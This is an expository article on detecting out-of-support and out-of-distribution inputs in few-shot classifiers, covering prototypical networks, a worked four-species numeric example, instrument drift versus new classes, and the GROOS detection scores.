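# Out-of-support and out-of-distribution inputs in few-shot classifiers

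## Few-shot classifiers and inputs that belong to none of their classes

A few-shot classifier learns to sort inputs into classes from a few labelled examples of each class, usually between one and ten. Ordinary image classifiers learn from hundreds or thousands of examples per class, more than someone studying a rare disease or an obscure insect can collect. Few-shot classifiers are usually built on the assumption that every input belongs to one of the classes they have examples of, but this assumption often fails in practice.

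Kvinge, Howland and colleagues (2021), in *One Representation to Rule Them All*, illustrate the failure with a collection of dog photographs. A user labels a few Newfoundlands and a few pugs, but the collection also contains unlabelled Labradors and Tibetan terriers. The right answer for a Labrador is "neither", but a standard few-shot classifier will label it a Newfoundland or a pug because those are its only options. If a scanned handwritten digit turned up in the same folder, "neither" would again be right, but for a different reason, since the digit is not a dog photograph and never belonged to the collection.

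The Labrador is an out-of-support (OOS) input because it comes from the same data as the labelled examples but belongs to a class that has none. The digit is out-of-distribution (OOD) because it comes from different data. A Labrador differs from a Newfoundland in coat and build, but a digit looks almost nothing like either dog, so a detector that catches digits may well miss Labradors.

Scientists and doctors often meet inputs like the Labrador. To rule them out, an expert would have to go through an entire dataset and list every class in it, which Kvinge and colleagues say takes too much time and money. Sometimes nobody can write the list because a class is still unknown. In *Open-Set Likelihood Maximization for Few-Shot Learning*, Boudiaf, Bennequin and colleagues (2023) give the example of an undiscovered fungus species. Other classes are well known but have too few examples. *A Benchmark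 Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) concerns epileptic seizures in EEG, the electrical recording of brain activity. Its known classes are four seizure types with at least twelve patients each. Absence, tonic, simple partial and myoclonic seizures, which are rarer in the data, serve as the unknowns that a classifier should reject. Twelve patients per class is more than most few-shot classifiers get, but a shortage of examples leaves classes out in the same way.

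### From labelled examples to a forced choice

A support set consists of the labelled examples for one task. A query is an unlabelled input that the classifier must handle, and an episode is a support set together with its queries. A "5-way 5-shot" episode has five classes with five labelled examples each, or 25 labelled examples in all.

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) observe in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* that a neural network retrained on 25 pictures would badly overfit. Few-shot methods therefore do most of their learning beforehand, in an encoder, a network that turns an input into a list of numbers called features. Developers train the encoder on other classes with plenty of examples, then apply it to new ones. In miniImageNet, a common benchmark of 100 image classes with 600 pictures each, researchers train on 64 classes, tune on 16 and draw the test episodes from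 the remaining 20. Training often imitates the test. Each step picks a few classes at random, builds a small support set and some queries from them, and adjusts the encoder so that the queries get the right labels.

The method of Snell and colleagues, Prototypical Networks, needs very little beyond the encoder. Write $f(x)$ for the features of an input $x$, and $S_k$ for the support examples of class $k$. The method averages the features of those examples:

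$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i)$$

The average $c_k$ is the prototype of the class. For each query, the method measures the distance $d$ from the query's features to every prototype, and a function called softmax turns the $K$ distances into probabilities:

$$P(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-d(f(x), c_k))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(-d(f(x), c_j))}$$

The query gets the label of the nearest prototype.

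The denominator sums over only the $K$ known classes, so their probabilities always add up to one and leave no probability for "none of these". A query that is far from every prototype still has a nearest one. Adding the same amount to all $K$ distances leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels between numerator and denominator. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between the distances and don't indicate whether the query is close to any prototype.

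One might hope that a strange query would at least get an uncertain answer. With the squared Euclidean distance that Snell and colleagues use, it need not. For two classes the logarithm of the odds works out as

$$\log\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=2\mid x)} = 2\,(c_1-c_2)\cdot f(x) + \lVert c_2\rVert^2 - \lVert c_1\rVert^2$$

which grows without limit as $f(x)$ moves off in the direction from $c_2$ to $c_1$. A query can thus be very far from both prototypes and get a probability close to one. Kvinge and colleagues use the plain distance instead, and there the log-odds can never exceed the distance between the two prototypes. That is a ceiling on confidence, but a query far out along the same line reaches it.

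Snell and colleagues also show that, for squared Euclidean distance and some related distances, the softmax gives the probability that the query came from each known class, on the condition that it came from one of them. This result assumes that the features form one cluster per known class and that all the classes are equally common. The Labrador belongs to none of the known classes, so it doesn't meet the condition. According to Boudiaf and colleagues, a closed-set classifier (one that treats every query as belonging to a known class) gives such an input the label of the closest known class. Mehta, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *HyperMix*, note that standard few-shot methods misclassify all of these inputs because they have no way to reject them.

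Developers can add an "unknown" option using a score $s(x)$ that is higher for more familiar-looking queries and a threshold $\tau$. The classifier gives its usual label when $s(x) \ge \tau$ and answers "unknown" otherwise. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* uses this rule. The score may be the highest softmax probability or the negative distance to the nearest prototype, which retains the absolute distance that the softmax discards.

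### Out-of-support and out-of-distribution, defined

Let $C$ be the set of all classes in a data source. Class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of the source, and its inputs follow the distribution $p_c(x)$. The source as a whole is then a mixture:

$$p(x) = \sum_{c \in C} \pi_c\, p_c(x)$$

The support set covers some of these classes, $C_{\text{in}}$, and leaves out the others, $C_{\text{out}}$. A query of a known class comes from the covered part of the mixture. An OOS query comes from the uncovered part:

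$$p_{\text{out}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_{\text{out}}} \pi_c\, p_c(x)}{\sum_{c \in C_{\text{out}}} \pi_c}$$

An OOD query comes from some other distribution $q \neq p$. The user generally does not know what $C_{\text{out}}$ contains.

These definitions depend on where a query came from, which a detector must infer from the query alone. The features of a black Labrador may be closer to the Newfoundland prototype than those of some Newfoundlands. The OOS label can also change between episodes. If the user adds five labelled Labradors to the support set, the same photograph belongs to a known class in the next episode, but the digit remains OOD whichever breeds the user labels.

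Every OOS query is also OOD if the known classes alone are the reference, because $p_{\text{out}}$ differs from their distribution. Labradors, for example, do not look like Newfoundlands or pugs. Kvinge and colleagues accept this but argue that the difference is slight and arbitrary compared with those that OOD detectors were built to find. Whether that makes OOS detection a separate problem remains in dispute.

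Another pair of terms, covariate shift and semantic shift, describes what has changed. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) define both in terms of the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Covariate shift changes how the inputs look while the classes stay the same, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Semantic shift introduces classes that the classifier was not given, which also changes the inputs because the new classes look different. (The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) associates unseen classes with "concept shift" instead.) A Newfoundland photographed in infrared is pure covariate shift. The Labrador in an ordinary photograph is semantic shift relative to the support set, and a Labrador in infrared combines the two.

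Most research on "OOD detection" is about semantic shift, according to Yang and colleagues. In that literature, the ordinary Labrador counts as OOD and the infrared Newfoundland usually does not, which is almost the reverse of the definitions above. The infrared Newfoundland has a correct label among the known classes, and for most tasks Yang and colleagues expect a good classifier to cope with covariate shift and find that label. They make an exception for high-risk work such as medical image classification, where the designers may want the system to refuse anything that departs from its training data. Whether a detector should reject the infrared Newfoundland therefore depends on the application.

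### Two meanings of "support"

In few-shot learning, the support is the set of labelled examples. In probability theory, the support of a distribution is roughly the region where it has nonzero probability. The phrase "out-of-support" is used in both senses, with the same abbreviation.

*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses "out-of-support" in the sense of probability theory. A problem is out-of-support when some region of the input space has zero probability in training and positive probability in testing. In one of the paper's examples, a program must choose actions that reach a goal, and the goals lie inside one box in training and inside a different box in testing. *Out-of-Support Generalisation via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (Nzoyem, 2026) uses the term the same way, for instance for air-quality data in which the training set stops at a certain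 ozone-sensor reading and the test set begins there. In both examples the aim is to predict correctly beyond the range of the training data, and there is no unknown class to reject.

The Labrador shows how much the two meanings differ. It has no example in the support set, but it lies inside the support of $p$ because the collection contains Labradors. An OOD query can also lie inside the support of $p$. A second collection might contain the same breeds in different proportions, mostly pugs. Its distribution would differ from $p$, but every photograph in it could have come from the first collection, so no detector that looks at one photograph at a time could detect the difference.

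A few-shot system also has at least two bodies of data that a query can fall outside: the encoder's training data and the user's current data source. Suppose a developer trained an encoder on everyday photographs, and a biologist uses it to identify mites on microscope slides. All the slides lie outside the encoder's training data, including those that show species in the support set. Kvinge and colleagues remark that a few-shot model in this position works exclusively out-of-distribution relative to its training set. The biologist's current data come from a narrower source, one laboratory with one microscope and one stain. A slide from another laboratory may fall outside that source even if it shows a species in the support set. An ordinary local slide of a new species falls inside the source but outside the support classes, so it is OOS.

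Comparing queries with the encoder's training data would help the biologist little, because known and unknown mites would both look unlike that data. Standard benchmarks have a milder version of this problem. A miniImageNet test episode draws its known and unknown classes from the same 20 test classes, so the encoder has trained on neither.

### One problem under several names

"Out-of-support" is one of many names for an input from an unlabelled class. Earlier work called such inputs "out-of-episode", but Kvinge and colleagues dropped that name because any query is part of its episode. In *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2020) distinguish open-set recognition from OOD detection. In their usage, unseen classes tend to come from the same dataset as the known ones, while OOD samples tend to come from other datasets or even consist of noise, and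 are often easier to detect. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) follows the same convention for videos and takes its unknown queries from the remaining classes of the dataset. In *OOD-MAML*, however, Jeong and Kim apply "out-of-distribution" to samples from unseen classes.

In chatbot research, OOS has another meaning, "out-of-scope". Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, divide out-of-scope requests into two kinds. For a banking system, a request for a banking service it does not support is in-domain but out-of-scope, while a question about an online TV show is out-of-domain. The most recent term appears in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026). High-confidence near-known unknowns are so close to a known class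 that the classifier accepts them with high confidence, and the paper reports that stronger encoders can make this risk worse.

| Name | Used by | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-support | Kvinge and colleagues | A query from the same data source whose class has no labelled example |
| Out-of-episode | Mehta and colleagues | A training example from a class that the current episode leaves out |
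| Near-OOD | Mehta and colleagues | A test query from a left-out class of the same dataset; "far-OOD" means another dataset |
| Open-set query | Boudiaf and colleagues | A query from a class outside the support set |
| In-domain out-of-scope | Zhang and colleagues | A request on the system's own subject that matches none of its intents |
| Near-known unknown | Chen and colleagues | An unknown input that resembles a known class closely enough to win high confidence |

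The match is close for the first four rows. The last two add a condition about meaning or resemblance that an OOS input need not meet. For example, a breed that looks like neither a Newfoundland nor a pug is still OOS.

### How researchers score a detector

Two measures recur in this field. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector ranks a random unknown input as more foreign than a random known one. If $s$ is the familiarity score from above, then, leaving ties aside,

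$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{unknown}}) < s(x_{\text{known}})\big)$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many papers multiply the figure by 100.

AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all possible thresholds, but a working system uses only one. FPR@90, the false positive rate at 90% recall, is the share of unknown inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 90% of known inputs. Lower values are better.

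A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still accept many unknown inputs. In 5-way 5-shot episodes on CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of small colour images, the best method that Mehta and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 82.4 and an FPR@90 of 53.7. Each episode has ten known and ten unknown queries. At the threshold that accepts 90% of known queries, the system accepts nine known queries and between five and six unknown ones on average, so more than a third of the queries it accepts get a wrong label because they belong to none of the classes. If only one query in ten were unknown, that share would fall to about 6% at the same threshold, with the same AUROC and FPR@90.

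## A worked example with four classes on a line

Suppose an instrument measures specimens of four species and returns one number for each. The species are equally common. Their readings follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −6, −2, 2 and 6. The example is invented, and the reading itself serves as the feature, so there is no encoder. A user has labelled specimens of the first two species only, so class −6 and class −2 are known, and every specimen of class 2 or class 6 is OOS. With $\varphi$ for the standard normal density, the source is

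$$p(x) = \tfrac14\big[\varphi(x+6)+\varphi(x+2)+\varphi(x-2)+\varphi(x-6)\big]$$

For now, let the prototypes sit exactly at −6 and −2, as they would with unlimited labelled examples.

### A density test cannot find the unknown species

A common approach to OOD detection is to model the source density and reject inputs where it is low. In this example, that approach does no better than guessing, even if the detector uses the exact $p$.

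Reflecting the line about zero swaps −6 with 6 and −2 with 2, so if $X$ is the reading of a random known specimen, $-X$ has the same distribution as the reading of a random unknown one. The density is symmetric, $p(-x) = p(x)$, so a score that depends on the reading only through $p(x)$ has the same distribution for known and unknown specimens. If one specimen of each kind is drawn independently, each is equally likely to have the higher score, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 (counting ties as half).

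The argument also applies to typicality tests, which accept an input when its log-density is close to the average for the source. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) examine these tests in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. Applied to one reading at a time, they too depend only on $p(x)$ and score 0.5 here. Le Lan and Dinh's own objection is that density depends on the choice of scale. If every reading is replaced by its percentile in the source, the density becomes flat and a density test can no longer distinguish between readings. Yet the specimens and their order are unchanged, with nearly all the known ones in the lower half.

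The exact 0.5 depends on the symmetry. If each known species made up 40% of the source and each unknown one 10%, the same test would have an AUROC above 0.9, and with the shares swapped it would fall below 0.1. A density test measures how rare a reading is in the source, which need not be related to whether anyone has labelled its species. It does catch readings that the source hardly ever produces. For example, any sensible density threshold would reject a reading of 20, which is fourteen standard deviations from the nearest centre.

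*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an even smaller example. Known data follow a normal distribution with mean 0, unknown data follow one with mean 2, and both have unit variance. Scoring by the true density of the known data gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model whose centre is wrongly placed far to the left ranks every reading by how far left it lies and reaches about 0.92, the best possible. The best detector therefore depends on where the unknown data are as well as where the known data are.

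### Softmax confidence far from the prototypes

Now take the few-shot classifier itself, with the softmax over plain distances that Kvinge and colleagues use. A reading of −2 is 0 from one prototype and 4 from the other, so the classifier's confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 0.982$$

A reading of 2 is at a distance of 4 from one prototype and 8 from the other. A reading of 6 is at distances of 8 and 12 from the same prototypes. The difference is 4 in both cases, and the classifier's confidence is 0.982 at all four class centres.

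This confidence detects unknown specimens worse than guessing would. It is at its maximum for every reading outside the interval from −6 to −2, and practically all the unknown specimens fall outside it. About half the known specimens fall inside the interval, where confidence is lower. A random unknown specimen therefore ties with a random known one half the time and has higher confidence the other half, which gives an AUROC of 0.25.

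With squared distances, confidence can get arbitrarily close to 1. The log-odds of class −2 against class −6 are $8x+32$, or 16 at −2, 48 at 2 and 80 at 6. The classifier is therefore more confident about the unknown species than the known ones, and the AUROC drops to about 0.001. Reversing the score would make it nearly perfect here, but only because both unknown species lie outside the known pair. An unknown species at −4, midway between the prototypes, would get a confidence near 0.5, the minimum.

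Better calibration would not help. For species with unit variance, halving the squared distances makes the probabilities exact, but only under Snell and colleagues' condition that the specimen belongs to a known class. At a reading of 2, the log-odds are then 24, which is correct because a specimen that had to be one of the two would almost certainly be class −2. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in classifiers trained on thousands of examples. A network trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane has a feature that separates the two.

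### Distance to the nearest prototype

The absolute distance, which Kvinge and colleagues test under the name MinDist, works much better. With a threshold of 2, the classifier accepts any reading within 2 of a prototype, here any reading from −8 to 0.

The classifier rejects a known specimen that falls more than two standard deviations from its class centre on the outer side, which happens to 2.3% of them. Another 2.3% fall on the wrong side of −4 and get the other known label, an ordinary classification error. Among unknown specimens, 2.3% of class 2 fall below zero and are accepted as class −2, while almost none of class 6 do, so the classifier accepts 1.1% of unknown specimens overall. Its AUROC is about 0.998.

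This is consistent with the proof above because the two involve different densities. Distance to the nearest prototype follows the density of the known classes alone, whereas the proof concerned the density of the whole source, in which the unknown species have peaks as high as the known ones. A developer who trains a density model on all the specimens in the collection, labelled or not, estimates the density of the whole source, which is useless for detecting the unknown species.

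The good result also depends on the gaps of four standard deviations between species, which real encoders do not always produce. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and a score based on distance to the known classes reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

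### The ideal score and what five examples leave out

The best possible score for OOS detection follows from Bayes' rule. In the notation of the previous section, the probability that a query with features $x$ belongs to a known class is

$$r(x) = \frac{\sum_{c \in C_{\text{in}}} \pi_c\, p_c(x)}{\sum_{c \in C} \pi_c\, p_c(x)}$$

This is the known classes' share of the density at $x$. To see why no score can do better, write $\pi_{\text{in}}$ for the total share of the known classes, $p_{\text{in}}$ for their joint density and $\pi_{\text{out}}$ for the total share of the unknown ones. Then

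$$r(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\pi_{\text{out}}}{\pi_{\text{in}}}\cdot\dfrac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}}$$

so $r$ ranks queries exactly as the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ does, in reverse. As Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain, the Neyman–Pearson lemma makes this ratio optimal: at any given rate of false alarms on known inputs, no other score catches more of the unknown ones.

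In the four-class example, $r$ falls steadily from left to right. Near zero it is very close to $1/(1+e^{4x})$, which gives 0.982 at −1, 0.5 at 0 and 0.018 at 1. A rule that accepts readings with $r$ above 0.5 therefore accepts every negative reading. It rejects 1.1% of known specimens and accepts 1.1% of unknown ones, and the AUROC of $r$ is 0.9994. Unlike the distance rule, it accepts the known specimens below −8, where no unknown species could be confused with them.

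For the same reason, the ideal score can't detect a broken instrument. A reading of −20 gets an $r$ of practically 1, because if it came from this source at all, it came from class −6. The density test easily rejects −20 but can't distinguish −2 from 2. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) states the corresponding limit for detectors trained with examples of unknown data: the probability that an input is known is the optimal score if the unknown inputs at test time follow the same distribution as those in training.

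A user with five labelled specimens per species can estimate only part of $r$. The centres are easier to estimate than the spread. Each estimated centre has a standard error of $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$, which raises the average share of class 2 that passes the distance rule from 2.3% to 3.4%. A variance estimate from five readings has a standard deviation of about 71% of the true value. Estimating the spread is much harder in a realistic feature space. Snell and colleagues' miniImageNet encoder produces 1,600 features, but the covariance matrix of five examples can describe variation in at most four directions.

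The remaining parts cannot be estimated from the support set. It contains five specimens of each species because the user chose to label five, so it doesn't show how common the species are. It also contains no samples from $p_{\text{out}}$. One option is to assume something about the unknown classes. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that thresholding the density of the known data is optimal if the unknown data are spread uniformly over the region in question, because the ratio then varies only through $p_{\text{in}}$. Unknown species with peaks at 2 and 6 violate that assumption.

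Unlabelled queries supply some of what is missing, because a large batch of them reveals the denominator $p(x)$. They still don't settle the numerator. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, show that one can shrink the shares of the known classes by any factor and move the difference into the unknown class without changing the density of the queries. Halve the known shares in the example, from 1/4 each to 1/8. The unknown part now makes up 3/4 of the source and has the density

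$$\tfrac16\big[\varphi(x+6)+\varphi(x+2)\big]+\tfrac13\big[\varphi(x-2)+\varphi(x-6)\big]$$

The total is still $p(x)$, but $r$ is halved everywhere. In this second world, half the specimens that read −2 belong to an unlabelled species that the instrument cannot distinguish from class −2. No number of unlabelled readings would rule this out.

Liu and colleagues list assumptions that would. One is that the shares are known in advance. Another, irreducibility, is that no class is partly a copy of another, which rules out the lookalike species by assumption. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) uses a stronger condition, that some region of the feature space contains only known classes, so that one can measure their shares there. Normal distributions never quite satisfy this condition because they overlap everywhere, though in this example readings below −8 come close for class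 −6.

### When the instrument drifts

So far every specimen has come from the original source. Now the instrument drifts and shifts every reading up or down by 3, while the prototypes and the threshold stay the same. This is a covariate shift because the species have not changed.

| Species | No drift | Drift of +3 | Drift of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 (known) | 95% labelled −6 | 84% labelled −2 | 84% rejected |
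| −2 (known) | 95% labelled −2 | 84% rejected | 84% labelled −6 |
| 2 (unknown) | 98% rejected | Almost all rejected | 84% labelled −2 |
| 6 (unknown) | Almost all rejected | Almost all rejected | 99.9% rejected |

With a drift of +3, class −2 centres on 1, beyond the threshold, and class −6 centres on −3, in the region labelled class −2. Only 16% of known specimens get their correct label. The classifier now accepts almost no unknown specimens, so results on those specimens alone would show an improvement. With a drift of −3, class 2 moves to −1 and most of its specimens are accepted as class −2. The rate of accepted unknowns rises from 1.1% to 42%.

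Single readings are poor evidence of the drift. After a drift of +3, the four centres are −3, 1, 5 and 9, and the first three are each one unit from an original centre. Only class 6, now centred at 9, regularly produces readings that look strange. About 21% of all readings now exceed 8, up from 0.6% before, so roughly four specimens in five give no obvious sign of the drift.

A batch of readings can reveal the drift. The variance of the source is 21, of which 1 comes from the spread within species and 20 from the distances between them. The mean of 100 readings therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{21}/10 \approx 0.46$, and a drift of 3 is about 6.5 times that. With only ten readings, the drift is about two standard errors. The user needs the original mean for comparison, which has to come from earlier unlabelled readings. The labelled specimens cannot provide it because they come only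 from the known species and average −4.

Shift is harder to detect in real data than in a single number with a large drift. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) simulated many kinds of shift in two sets of small images. Their best method, which compares a classifier's outputs on old and new images, detected 19% of the shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. When the shift consisted of removing some images of one class, the method detected it 7% of the time from 100 images. They also note that such a test compares whole batches, so it cannot show whether a particular sample is in or out of distribution.

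### Why drift and a new class can look identical

A larger batch makes drift easier to notice, but doesn't always make it possible to tell that drift is the cause. If the instrument now drifts by +4, the readings form four equal clusters at −2, 2, 6 and 10. The same clusters would appear if the instrument were fine but class −6 had vanished from the collection and a new species at 10 had replaced it.

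The right answers differ between the two cases. Under drift, a specimen with a reading of 2 belongs to class −2, and the classifier should label it so. Under the other explanation, it belongs to class 2, and the classifier should reject it. Similarly, a specimen with a reading of −2 belongs to class −6 under drift and to class −2 under the other explanation. Since the distribution of readings is the same in both cases, any method that uses only the labelled examples and the new readings must behave identically in both, and will be wrong in at least one.

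Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, prove a general result of this kind. When the known classes may shift while a new one appears, no algorithm can guarantee better than chance without further assumptions, even if a perfect classifier exists. They also show that two assumptions suffice given enough data: some available classifier separates the new class from the known ones without error, and the shifted known classes stay within the region they occupied in training.

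Suppose every species stayed strictly within two units of its centre. The second assumption would then rule out the drift of +4, because that drift would move class −2 to where no known specimen had been. The method would therefore attribute the readings to a new species. If the instrument had drifted, this would be wrong, and no one could detect the mistake from the readings.

The user can check for drift by running a labelled control specimen of class −6 through the instrument again. If it reads about −2, the instrument has drifted. One such measurement is enough to show this, which no number of unlabelled readings could do, because the user already knows the specimen's species.

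### What to do about each kind of input

The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can make the other worse. For example, a batch with no drift has a mean of 3 if seven in eight of its specimens belong to the two unknown species, in equal numbers. A drift of +3 would give the same mean. A user who assumed drift and subtracted 3 from every reading would move class 2 to −1, and the classifier would then assign 84% of its specimens to class −2.

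In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) likewise warn that adjusting a model's outputs for a change in disease prevalence can badly damage its calibration if the real cause is a new scanner. Their method first estimates the new prevalence, then resamples the reference images to match it and checks whether a difference remains. With 500 test images, it correctly identified changes in prevalence 85% of the time on average, and changes of scanner or imaging site 89% of the time. The method classifies a shift as a change in prevalence, a change in the images or a mixture of the two, with no option for a disease the model has never seen.

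The right response for each of the four species depends on whether the class is known and whether the source has shifted. The error rates below are for the distance rule with a threshold of 2, and those in the right-hand column also assume a drift of three units.

| | Same source | Shifted source |
|---|---|---|
| **Known class** | Error: 2.3% rejected and 2.3% given the wrong known label. Response: answer. | Error: 42% rejected and 42% given the wrong known label, in either direction of drift. Response: check the instrument and recalibrate. |
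| **Unknown class** | Error: 1.1% accepted as a known class. Response: ask an expert to label a new class. | Error: 42% accepted after a drift of −3, almost none after +3. Response: withhold the answer until the instrument is right, then measure again. |

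## The 2021 experiment that defined out-of-support detection

In 2019 Kuan-Chieh Wang, Paul Vicol and colleagues posted *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Few-Shot Classification* on the reviewing site OpenReview. They pointed out that real episodes often include queries whose class has no labelled example, called these queries "out-of-episode" and proposed two scores for finding them. Wang (2020) presented the subject in *Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML.

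Kvinge and colleagues say Wang's group was, to their knowledge, the first to state the problem. But Tan, Yu and colleagues published related work the same year in *Out-of-Domain Detection for Low-Resource Text Classification Tasks* (2019). They adapted Prototypical Networks so that a text classifier with few labelled examples could reject inputs from outside its domain.

In 2021, Kvinge and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, renamed the problem out-of-support detection. They added three scores to Wang's two and compared all five on data that resembled the encoder's training data and on data that did not.

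### The case for separate methods

Kvinge and colleagues argue that OOS detection is a separate problem that needs its own methods, partly because known and unknown classes differ only slightly. They cite a result from Wang's group, in which a few-shot version of a standard OOD score, the highest softmax probability, struggled to detect out-of-episode queries. The four-species example shows one way this can happen, since confidence there was the same at all four class centres. But the difference between known and unknown classes is a matter of degree, so its small size is a good reason to test detectors on harder inputs but a weaker reason to think that the methods must differ.

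The 2021 paper also points out that an OOD detector can usually learn what is normal from a large dataset, whereas a 5-way 5-shot episode provides only 25 examples from five classes. Having so few examples limits any detector, but it matters more when the unknown inputs resemble the known ones. Twenty-five dog photographs are probably enough to show that a digit doesn't belong, but they give a much poorer idea of how much Newfoundlands vary, which makes it harder to reject a similar breed.

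Finally, the definition of "unknown" changes with every episode. Suppose a detector ignores the support set and gives each photograph a fixed score, each episode picks its known classes at random, and every class supplies equally many queries. For any two breeds A and B, episodes with A known and B unknown are then as common as the reverse. If the detector ranks A as more familiar than B, it is right in the first case and wrong in the second. Its AUROC, averaged over episodes, is therefore exactly 0.5, regardless of how good its encoder is.

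So an OOS detector has to use the support set. This excludes detectors that compare every input with the same fixed data, but many OOD methods can still be used because they can be recomputed from each new support set. One example is a score based on distance to the nearest known class. Li and colleagues tested such a score as an OOD detector, and Wang's group proposed one for few-shot classifiers.

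### Five scores

All five methods start from a Prototypical Network with $K$ known classes. The distance from the query's features $f(x)$ to the prototype $c_k$ of class $k$ is $d_k = \lVert f(x) - c_k\rVert$.

MinDist, from Wang's group, is the distance rule of the four-species example:

$$s_{\text{MinDist}}(x) = -\min_k d_k$$

The same group's Learnable Class Boundary network, or LCBO, replaces the distance with a small neural network $h$. This network takes a prototype and the query's features and returns a number, and the score is the highest number over the known classes:

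$$s_{\text{LCBO}}(x) = \max_k h\big(c_k, f(x)\big)$$

A learned boundary can be wider in some directions than in others, whereas MinDist uses a sphere of the same radius around every prototype. Wang's group also added a term to the training objective to train the network to recognise unknown queries. Kvinge and colleagues found that their own methods worked well without this term.

Background Detection, one of the three additions, gives the softmax an extra option at a constant distance $M$ from every query. The probability of that option serves as the score, and a high value means that the query is foreign:

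$$u_{\text{back}}(x) = \frac{e^{-M}}{e^{-M} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-d_k}}$$

For a given encoder, the constant $M$ shifts all the scores without changing the ranking of queries, which depends only on the sum in the denominator. The nearest prototype dominates that sum. With five classes, $-\log\sum_k e^{-d_k}$ is never more than $\log 5 \approx 1.6$ below the smallest distance, so Background Detection ranks queries much as MinDist would if both used the same encoder. During training, $M$ influences where the encoder puts the classes.

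GROOS, short for Generic Representation Out-Of-Support detection, is the paper's main proposal. It replaces the constant with the distance to a fixed point $g$ in feature space. The name comes from algebraic geometry, where a generic point stands for a whole geometric object and no particular part of it. In the same way, $g$ is meant to represent the data as a whole and no single class. With $d_g = \lVert f(x) - g\rVert$, the score is

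$$u_{\text{GROOS}}(x) = \frac{e^{-d_g}}{e^{-d_g} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-d_k}}$$

If $u_{\text{GROOS}}(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, the classifier answers "unknown". Otherwise it gives the label of the nearest prototype.

Kvinge and colleagues put $g$ at the origin and add a final trainable layer, $L(z) = Wz + b$, to the encoder. This layer makes the exact position of $g$ unimportant. Changing $b$ shifts all the features by the same amount, so it can move any arrangement of the classes around another fixed point to the origin.

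Centered GROOS uses the same formula but recomputes the generic point in each episode, as the average of all the support examples $S$ and all the queries $Q$:

$$g = \frac{1}{|S|+|Q|}\sum_{x \in S \cup Q} f(x)$$

The four species on a line show how differently GROOS and MinDist can behave. If classes −6 and −2 are known and $g$ is at 0, a reading of −2 gets a GROOS score of 0.12, and readings of 2 and 6 both get 0.88, so a threshold of 0.5 correctly accepts the first and rejects the other two. A reading of −20 is 14 from class −6 and 20 from $g$, so its score is 0.002 and the classifier confidently accepts it as class −6. MinDist easily rejects it, because even the nearest known class is far away. GROOS compares the query's distance to the known classes with its distance to the middle of the data, so it can accept an input that lies far beyond a known class.

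GROOS also fails in some episodes with no foreign readings. Suppose the user had labelled classes −2 and 2 instead. A reading of 6, from an unlabelled species, would be 4 from class 2 and 6 from $g$. It would score 0.12, the same as a reading of 2, so no threshold could reject the 6 and accept the 2.

### Where the classes have to be

Kvinge and colleagues work out which arrangements avoid such failures. The same specimen may come from a known class in one episode and an unknown class in the next, and its features should lead to the right answer both times. For an example $x$ of class $i$, they require

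$$\lVert f(x)-c_i\rVert < \lVert f(x)-g\rVert < \lVert f(x)-c_j\rVert \quad\text{for every other class } j$$

When class $i$ has labelled examples, the left-hand inequality means the query is nearer to its own prototype than to $g$, so the classifier labels it. When class $i$ has none, the right-hand inequality means the query is nearer to $g$ than to any remaining prototype, so the classifier rejects it. Class 6 on the line violates the right-hand inequality because it is nearer to class 2 than to the generic point.

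The inequalities describe a classifier that chooses the nearest of the $K+1$ points, but they don't guarantee success with a threshold on the softmax. With five known classes, an unknown query that satisfies them can have any GROOS score above 1/6, and a known query can have any score below 1/2. These ranges overlap, so a working system also needs some margin between the distances.

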